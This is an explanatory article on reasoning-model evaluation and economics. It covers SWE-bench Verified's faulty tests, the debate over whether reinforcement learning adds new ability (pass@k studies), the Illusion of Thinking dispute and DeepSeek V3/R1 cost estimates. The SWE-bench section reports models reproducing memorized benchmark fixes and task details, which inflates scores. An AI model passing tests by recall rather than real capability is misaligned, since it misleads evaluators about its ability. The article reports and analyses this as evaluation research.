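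OpenAI's results suggest that reasoning models can make large gains in software repair. On SWE-bench Verified, o1-preview scored 8.1 points higher than GPT-4o, o1 gained another 8.6, and an early version of o3 gained 22.8 more. OpenAI attributes o3's gain to using more computation in training, but does not say how much of that training involved software projects. Unlike DeepSeek, OpenAI gave each model up to five tries to produce a candidate repair.

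### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI had created this version of the test in 2024 by having experts remove faulty tasks from an older one. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

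OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints (notes in the code about the kind of data a variable holds). Its tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", which appears nowhere in the task, so a good repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that were not in the task description.

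These percentages imply about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the test. A model that met every stated requirement but could not guess the unstated ones would score at most about 84%. The remaining differences between leading models would then depend largely on how well they guessed or remembered the unstated requirements.

OpenAI found evidence that models had memorized some of the tasks. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's chain of thought included the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the changed line of code when given only a task's ID.

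These examples show that the models' training data included some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI did not examine R1. The faulty tests affect every model, so they matter less for comparing R1 with V3 than for comparing models near the top of the scale. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, models must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks to reach 80.3%. Some tests were so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass, while others were too strict, as in SWE-bench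 Verified.

Both benchmarks take their tasks from the history of real projects. The projects' developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model is not given, and had no reason to allow for other solutions. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. It also points to GDPval, a test in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the work as a whole. Reviewers can accept an unexpected solution and reject a poor one that happens to pass the tests, but this grading takes far more time and money.

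## New ability or more reliable use of old ability

R1-Zero's improvement on AIME 2024 may mean that it learned to solve problems its base model could never solve, or that it now almost always solves problems its base model solved only occasionally.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes between expanding a model's capability and improving its efficiency. Training can do both, either or neither. A model's capability boundary is the set of problems it would solve at least once in unlimited attempts. Training expands capability if the trained model can solve a problem outside the base model's boundary. It improves efficiency on a problem if both models can solve it but the trained one succeeds in a larger share of attempts.

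Researchers can't give a model unlimited attempts, and with enough attempts even a program that picked tokens at random would write a correct solution. They therefore use pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, usually with *k* between 64 and 1,024. A model that fails 128 times in a row probably has a success rate below about 2.3%, but the rate could still be above zero.

An invented test of ten problems shows how pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions.

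| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on five problems | 40% | 90% |
| Success rate on two others | 2% | 30% |
| Success rate on another two | 2% | 0% |
| Success rate on the last one | 0% | 0% |
| pass@1 for the whole test | 20.8% | 51.0% |
| pass@16 | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| pass@256 | 89.8% | 70.0% |

The trained model scores more than twice as high with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 35. If training had left the third row at 2%, pass@256 would have stayed at about 90%. In both cases, the trained model solves no problems that the base model could not.

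GRPO can plausibly cause such losses. A group of 16 wrong answers provides no training signal, and a problem that the model solves 2% of the time produces such a group 72% of the time. Meanwhile, updates from other problems can make the model even less likely to find the correct solution.

### The case against new ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards mostly works like this example. Their argument has four premises:

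1. If a model solves a problem at least once in an affordable number of attempts, the problem is within its ability.
2. If reinforcement learning added new abilities, trained models would therefore solve more problems than their base models at large *k*.
3. At large *k*, the base models solve at least as many.
4. The base models' rare successes are mostly real solutions, not lucky guesses.

They concluded that current methods make models better at finding solutions they could already produce. They left open whether better methods could do more.

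For mathematics, the researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions trained by GRPO. The six tests ranged from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, to AIME 2024. The models had up to 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and 128 on most of the others. The trained models led on every test when limited to one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up when allowed tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures.

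Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

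Most of the loss at pass@256 came late in training. After step 150, the model improved by 16 points on its training problems but by only 3 on new ones, so by then it was largely fitting its training set. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three matched or slightly beat the base model at pass@256 on the new problems, and all six did on MATH-500. These results are better evidence that training adds no new ability than that it removes some.

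The lists of solved problems also show little sign of new ability. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests it could easily have written them itself. They checked this on only two AIME problems, so the result is weak evidence that all the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model.

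### Lucky guesses

The premise about lucky guesses is most open to doubt in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would score 64% at pass@1024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one correct chain of thought. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, five of the six they could judge had one.

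One of the AIME solutions they print as correct shows that judging the working is not simple. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the listed items. On its third try, the base model uses the right method but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. The model can evidently use the method, but a strict marker would reject the working.

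*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K. It uses the usual formula for pass@k but counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the working are right. If a model reaches the right answer to a problem three times in 1,024 attempts, each time by faulty reasoning, it scores 1 on pass@1024 and 0 on CoT-Pass@1024.

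They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model was trained. The benefit was much less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model also soon found correctly reasoned solutions, and there was no benefit on Minerva Math.

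Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding correct answers can improve the reasoning behind them. Suppose that 20% of a model's chains of thought are sound. Sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed ones 10%. The mean reward is then 0.26, and GRPO gives sound chains an average advantage of +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, even though nobody grades the reasoning itself. But flawed chains that happen to reach the right answer are still rewarded. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model's answers to easy training questions were nearly all correct after 180 steps, but a substantial share still contained faulty reasoning.

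This reply weakens the AIME evidence but is not conclusive. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of R1 judged the reasoning, and it may favour the style of models trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers had it check each chain several times and confirmed some of its verdicts by hand, but they compared only one pair of models. Lucky guesses also cannot explain the programming results, since a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

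### Longer training

Another reply is that Yue and colleagues stopped training too early. Their longest run had 450 steps, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) extended training to thousands of steps, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports that this kept improving the model's reasoning. ProRL also used a wide range of tasks and, like DeepSeek, periodically replaced the reference copy. Its developers reported new patterns of reasoning but, as Wen and colleagues note, also acknowledged some loss at pass@k.

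Both effects could occur in the same training run. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first favours solutions the model already finds easily, which can narrow its range, and later explores less likely ones, which can widen it. In the long training run in the table above, the range did not widen again, but that run used a single small set of problems.

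*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but as training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256, whereas training on easier ones could lower it. A problem with a 2% success rate fails eight times in a row about 85% of the time, so many of these hard problems were probably already solvable at a low rate.

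*What Broke & Why* reports that its base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Long training runs are expensive, and this result led the team to cancel one it had planned. The team had not tried ProRL's recipe, though, so the result is only weak evidence about whether that recipe works.

### Where training adds ability

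Researchers cannot tell exactly what an ordinary base model has already learned, because its training text is too large and often secret. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. For each problem, a program turned a network of interdependent quantities into a story, such as one about animals in a zoo. The researchers could set the exact number of operations and check every step of the working.

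Their models had 100 million parameters and first learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths:

| Problems tested | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| 2 to 10 operations, as in the original training | Higher pass@1, no gain at pass@128 |
| 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved | Higher pass@128 after training on problems of this length |
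| 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved | Higher pass@128 after training on problems with 11 to 14 operations |

The gains at pass@128 reached 42%. They appeared only when the original training had not already covered the tested problems well and the problems used for reinforcement learning were hard for the model but still within its reach. The model also needed some earlier exposure to the material. With a new kind of story, reinforcement learning failed if simple examples of it had made up 0.1% or less of the original training data, but succeeded if they had made up 1%.

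Zhang and colleagues think this reconciles the two sides. Base models are trained on a great deal of ordinary mathematics and code, so the tests Yue and colleagues used left little room for new ability. The models Zhang and colleagues used are thousands of times smaller than R1 and were trained on only one kind of problem, so the 1% figure may not carry over to large models. But the general pattern fits the other evidence quite well.

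Later studies mostly found no expansion in the range of familiar mathematics problems that models could solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then added a few of a stronger model's worked solutions to problems near or just beyond the limit of what each model could solve, and applied reinforcement learning again. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models', but some of that ability came from the stronger model.

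*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. This is not very surprising, because the initial failure was a single greedy answer and the model already had a 23.5% chance of success per attempt.

On unfamiliar tasks, however, trained models have solved problems that their base models rarely or never solved. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a model on mazes it had to read from pictures. The base model solved no maze with two or more turns in up to 512 attempts, while the trained model solved about 10% of those with two turns. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a controlled study, reinforcement learning let a model reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts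 that the base model could hardly ever solve in 1,024. Solving these problems by the usual rules took more tokens than the answer limit allowed, so the model needed a shorter method.

### Small improvements and long problems

A model can become able to solve a new problem without learning any new step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a five-step problem. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises the rate per step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or 16.8%.

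Wang and colleagues count this as a new ability because the base model would typically fail in all 128 attempts. But its chance of succeeding at least once would be 27% in 128 attempts and 92% in 1,024, so Yue and colleagues could fairly say that training made a rare success common. The case for a new ability is stronger with ten steps. The base model's chance per attempt is then about six in a million, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts would be only 0.6%. The trained model would succeed on 2.8% of single attempts.

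To test the idea, Wang and colleagues invented algebraic systems that could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They trained models only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The trained models solved some problems that they could not solve before, and their success rate on a problem correlated closely with the product of their success rates on its steps. However, the models got worse at some skills, because training maximises the average reward and can lower performance on a few kinds of problem in order to raise it on others.

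The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as an ability. A model that becomes more reliable at each step of a long problem can, in practice, solve whole problems that it could not solve before. A user who has to rely on one answer benefits whether the ability is new or an old one used more reliably.

### What this means for R1

Yue and colleagues did not test R1-Zero or its base model, V3-Base, and the largest model they trained or compared had 32 billion parameters. Still, there are good reasons to think V3-Base already had much of the ability R1-Zero later used. DeepSeek itself believes that base models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning. While developing GRPO in 2024, it also noticed that reinforcement learning improved single answers more than it improved pass@k.

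Liu and colleagues found more direct evidence in V3-Base's output, which contained phrases of self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. One answer included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." All the base models they tested could also sometimes solve MATH problems within eight attempts, so reinforcement learning had correct answers to reward from the start. The growing length of R1-Zero's answers is weaker evidence of a new ability, because GRPO's length bias may account for part of the growth.

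Their other experiments show that recovering an old ability can easily look like gaining a new one. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, but 7.9% with DeepSeek's template. Reinforcement learning brought it to about 40% in both cases, given suitable training questions. The gain was about 32 points with the template and 7 without it, and most of the larger gain recovered points lost to the template. With a template that suited the model, training on grade-school questions nearly doubled its score on much harder tests, which suggests that training improved its use of knowledge it already had.

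Reinforcement learning barely improved Llama-3.2-3B, however, until Liu and colleagues had trained it further on mathematical text. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that the original training must supply the basic skills.

Some evidence suggests that R1 offers more than extra attempts would. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 with the chat model DeepSeek-V3 using the same total number of tokens for each, so V3 could make many more attempts. V3 nearly matched R1 on MATH-500, but R1 was ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025. V3 is not R1's base model, and contamination may have helped V3 on the older tests. Still, the result makes it unlikely that R1's advantage on new problems comes only from using more tokens.

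### The Illusion of Thinking

The main subject of the paper by Shojaee and colleagues, who work at Apple, is whether high scores on mathematics and programming tests show a general ability to reason. A model could have gained a real ability in competition mathematics and still fail at other tasks that require careful steps. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

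- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers have to swap places by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.
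- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" used puzzles of increasing size to compare R1 with V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and a program checked every move. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models were ahead, even when the non-reasoning models could spend the same number of tokens on extra attempts. On large ones, all the models failed completely. R1 solved Tower of Hanoi 18.2% of the time with eight disks and never with nine.

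Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt did not help them. Claude almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed at an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that it had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. They concluded that reasoning models do not develop general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

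In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) argued that the tests were at fault. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the researchers had marked models as failing those puzzles. Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks needs some 82,000 tokens at about ten tokens per move, which is over the limit. Some models also stopped early and explained that the full list of moves would be too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy, though the number of trials was small.

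In response, Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping the unsolvable puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi tests with more than 12 disks. Their main result still holds, because the models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs and at Tower of Hanoi with eight or nine disks, which takes only about 2,600 to 5,100 tokens. With ten disks, the first wrong move usually came within the first 100 of 1,023, so the models were making mistakes, not just shortening their answers. Lawsen's programs show that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out move by move.

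"Collapse" may still be too strong a word for the Tower of Hanoi results. R1's 18.2% success rate on eight disks, which take 255 moves, is what we would expect from a model that gets each move right 99.3% of the time. At the same rate per move, it would solve five disks 81% of the time, seven disks 43% and nine disks 3%. A small, constant error rate can thus produce a steep fall without any sudden loss of reasoning. Accumulated errors are not the whole explanation, since Claude sometimes failed earlier on 12 disks than on ten, and an 11-move puzzle has too few moves for errors to build up much.

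The puzzles therefore show a real limit, but a narrower one than the paper's title suggests. The models tested, all from the first half of 2025 or earlier, were poor at carrying out long procedures exactly without tools, and their skill at one puzzle did not reliably extend to another. GPT-6.2 Astra, using its own memory features, has since solved every game in ARC-AGI-3, which also requires long sequences of moves.

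## What the training costs included

Reports on R1 used the word "cost" for at least four quantities:

- The *final-run cost* is the price of the computing time for the training runs that produced the released model.
- *Total research computing* also includes the experiments, failed runs and unreleased models behind it, and companies usually report it for a whole year.
- The *cost of owning the hardware* is what a company spends to buy its servers and keep them running, whatever it uses them for.
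- The *price* is what users pay, normally per million tokens.

The estimated cost of owning DeepSeek's hardware is hundreds of times the cost of the final training run. Both figures can be correct, and neither determines the price.

### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800 GPU, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek estimated its training costs by multiplying the number of GPU hours (one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. The table combines the figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and *DeepSeek-R1*.

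| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3, total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
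| **Added for R1, total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, which took 3.7 days, or about 180,000 GPU hours, to process a trillion tokens. The 14.8 trillion tokens of training text therefore took 2.66 million GPU hours, or 55 days.

The dollar figures are less certain than the GPU hours because DeepSeek used its own cluster and based its estimate on a notional rent of $2 per hour. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume $1.50 to $3.00 per hour for similar chips. At those rates, V3 would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million, and the extra training for R1 between $220,000 and $440,000.

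DeepSeek's V3 report gives $5.6 million as the cost of training the model, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much that part contributes, and developers may run hundreds of them before the final training run. Most news coverage in January 2025 did not mention that the figure excluded these costs.

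The $294,000 figure for R1 excludes the cost of training V3's base model, from which R1 started. Repeating the work from scratch would mean paying for both, about $5.9 million in total, of which V3 accounts for 95%. The press had quoted "under $6 million" as R1's cost. That figure was for V3 alone, but it also happens to be correct for the two combined.

The 80 hours reported for R1 are the elapsed time for its own training, with 512 chips running at once, but they are also misread as the total training time. One chip would have needed nearly five years. DeepSeek had already spent 198 hours on the same 512 chips training R1-Zero, whose answers it used to start R1. It had also spent 55 days training the base model. The paper also gives R1's training time as "about 4 days", or 96 hours, but only 80 hours matches the 41,000 GPU hours in its table.

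The R1 table also omits the cost of DeepSeek's first experiments, which tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips. It leaves out the training of the six distilled models too, though that was probably inexpensive. Fine-tuning R1 itself on the 800,000 samples meant two or three passes over 4.3 billion tokens. At V3's rate of 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, that comes to about 2,000 GPU hours, or $4,000, so nearly all of the $294,000 went to reinforcement learning.

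### Checking the V3 figure

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated its costs. Epoch AI found this implausible and published a calculation in January 2025 to show why. It first estimated how many arithmetic operations the training needed:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, a model performs about two operations per active parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

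Epoch AI then compared this with the most the chips could do. An H800 can perform up to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the low-precision format DeepSeek used, or 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations over 2.66 million GPU hours. The training therefore used about 23% of the hardware's capacity. The reported hours were more than sufficient, whereas a result above 100% would have proved them false. Epoch AI was more puzzled by why the run had been so expensive.

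Mixture-of-experts models are hard to train efficiently because the experts sit on different chips, and each token's intermediate results have to be sent to eight experts in almost every layer. On pessimistic assumptions, Epoch AI estimated that one part of this traffic would take 11 days, and all of it could take longer than the 55 days of the training run. DeepSeek got around this by transferring data while the chips were calculating and by having experts on nearby chips work on the same tokens.

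Others doubted the figure because V3 seemed too good for so little computation. Meta's Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much and did considerably worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed this to newer design ideas that Llama lacked. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 30.8 million GPU hours, more than 11 times as many as V3, but it also uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses.

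A second check gave a similar result. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses the rule of thumb that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens for V3. Its formulas then predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million hours that DeepSeek reported. The paper predicts a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumes a much lower price per GPU hour.

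These calculations show that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, but they cannot prove that the figures are true. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepted the $6 million figure but pointed out that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of training tokens. If V3 had trained on twice as many tokens as reported at the same efficiency, the true cost would be twice as high. There is no evidence that it did, and the reported 14.8 trillion tokens is normal for a model of this kind.

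### Rerunning the estimate for R1

DeepSeek's January paper gave no cost for R1's extra training, so Epoch AI estimated it from the graphs and from DeepSeek's earlier work. It used the formula

operations = steps × answers per step × tokens per answer × 37 billion × 8

The 8 operations per active parameter are four to generate each token and four to train on it. Generating a token normally takes two, but V3's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier ones, needs unusually many operations in long texts and roughly doubles that number.

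Epoch AI had to guess how many answers R1-Zero generated per step. It assumed 65,536 because DeepSeek had used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each in earlier work, and it called this the biggest source of uncertainty in the estimate. The revised paper later disclosed that R1-Zero generated 512 answers per step. The right-hand column below puts the disclosed settings into the same formula. Neither Epoch AI nor DeepSeek made this recalculation, which keeps Epoch AI's estimate of 4,000 tokens per answer because DeepSeek did not state the average.

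| | Epoch AI's assumptions | Disclosed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Tokens per answer | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Operations | 6.1 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²¹ |
| GPU hours at 23% utilisation | 490,000 | 5,100 |
| Cost at $2 per hour | $1 million | $10,000 |

R1-Zero thus needed about a hundredth of the operations that Epoch AI had assumed. But it took 101,000 GPU hours, not 5,100, so the chips must have worked at about 1.2% of their capacity, compared with 23% for V3.

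Epoch AI had considered a utilisation of 5% and called it unrealistic. It overestimated the number of operations by a factor of about 100 and the efficiency by a factor of about 20, and the two errors partly cancelled. Its estimate of $1 million for everything R1 added to V3 was about three and a half times the $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported. That is respectable for an estimate made from graphs, though much of its accuracy was due to luck.

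The 1.2% utilisation estimate is uncertain, mainly because it depends on the length of the answers, which grew during training. DeepSeek also doubled the token limit after step 8,200, beyond the part of the run that Epoch AI could see. An average of 8,000 tokens per answer would put utilisation at 2% to 3%, but it is hard to arrive at a figure near 23%.

Such a low figure is believable because of how the training works. R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers at a time and then learned from them in 16 steps. The run had 650 of these rounds, each lasting about 18 minutes. Epoch AI noted that DeepSeek's public service wrote about 50 tokens per second for each user. At that speed, an answer of 4,000 tokens takes 80 seconds, but one that reaches the original limit of 32,768 takes 11 minutes. Most answers would be finished long before the slowest, and many chips would sit mostly idle in the meantime.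 DeepSeek's paper describes measures to shorten this wait. Generating text is also inefficient because a model has to finish one token before starting the next, whereas in ordinary training it processes a whole text at once.

In later work for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. R1-Zero's utilisation is below the first range and near the bottom of the second. Training cost estimates based on an operation count and a typical efficiency can therefore be badly wrong for reasoning models, even when the count is right.

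### What the final run leaves out

Nathan Lambert accepted DeepSeek's figure for the final run but objected to using it as the cost of the model. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, he argued that developers normally test ideas in thousands of small runs before a large one. He estimated that the experiments for V3's main training had used two to four times as much computation as the run itself. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 per GPU hour, those experiments would have cost another $11 million to $22 million.

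Lambert's team at the research institute Ai2 fine-tuned about 1,000 models to develop the training recipe for one released model, Tülu 3, and only the last of them would appear in a table like DeepSeek's. Lambert also pointed out that V3's fine-tuning used data from an early R1 model, whose training isn't counted in V3's total.

Lambert estimated that DeepSeek's total spending for a year, including chips, electricity and staff, was closer to $500 million. V3's report lists 139 technical authors, so salaries alone could easily exceed $10 million. Lambert said he knew little about business costs in China and could not say whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips, so the $500 million is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate. It also covers the whole company, which was developing other models and serving users at the time.

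The multiple of two to four was Lambert's judgement of common practice, but some evidence is now available to test it. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models each company had released, and added Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

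| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Final runs made up less than half of the spending at all three, although OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 would imply total research computing of $26 million to $61 million. Lambert's multiple gives a total of $17 million to $28 million for V3, so his multiple may have been a little low.

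The shares are rough because the companies disclosed only their total spending, and Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from the number of operations, an assumed utilisation and an assumed price per hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a plausible range of 6.4% to 23.5%. Z.ai's total leaves out research run on servers it owned, and including that research would lower its share.

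Applying them to DeepSeek requires another assumption, because research for one model often serves the next. V3 uses a memory-saving attention mechanism that DeepSeek developed for an earlier model, V2. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reports that developing the mechanism took a team several months. It would be arbitrary to count either all or none of that work as a cost of V3.

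Denain and Wu also asked whether companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments, since they can see which ideas have already worked. If so, they would spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. Lambert expected something similar for reasoning models. He thought that once OpenAI had shown o1 was possible, many teams would build the same thing for a tenth of the cost.

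The omissions matter most in comparisons. It is fair to compare the cost of DeepSeek's final run with that of another company's final run, since every developer also runs experiments. Unfair comparisons with other companies' annual budgets led some people to think DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

### The servers

SemiAnalysis published the largest estimates of DeepSeek's spending. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H800. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. They wrote that calling $6 million the cost of V3 was like quoting the cost of one part from a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product.

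The best argument for counting the servers as part of V3's cost is that DeepSeek could not have built the model without a large stock of chips for experiments. A company that rented 2,048 chips for two months, with no earlier research, would not have produced V3. This mattered to investors who wanted to know whether a newcomer could enter the market for $6 million.

But DeepSeek shared the servers with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it, and the two used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training, so only part of their cost belongs to V3. Suppose the servers last four years and the $944 million covers the same period. The total of $2.5 billion then pays for 1.75 billion GPU hours, at about $1.45 each. V3's final run used 0.16% of those hours, so its share would be about $4 million, or $8 million if half of the chips' time went unused. SemiAnalysis's figures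 are therefore compatible with DeepSeek's $5.6 million.

The estimate of 50,000 chips is also hard to check. It comes from SemiAnalysis's model of the chip market, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. Amodei used the same number, but he took it from press reports and said he could not be certain of it, so his essay does not independently support the estimate.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis suspected that the January paper on R1 left out how much computing the model had taken because the amount would reveal how many chips DeepSeek had. According to figures DeepSeek published later, R1-Zero and R1 each ran on 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster already described in the V3 report, and the extra training took 5% as many GPU hours as V3. These figures leave out failed runs, but they weaken the suspicion because they don't suggest that DeepSeek was hiding a large number of chips.

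### The falling cost of training

Amodei objected that the cost was less surprising than it seemed. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls every year as developers find better designs and chips improve. A 2020 paper by his team estimated the gain from better methods alone at a factor of 1.68 per year. By 2025, he guessed that the overall gain was about a factor of four per year.

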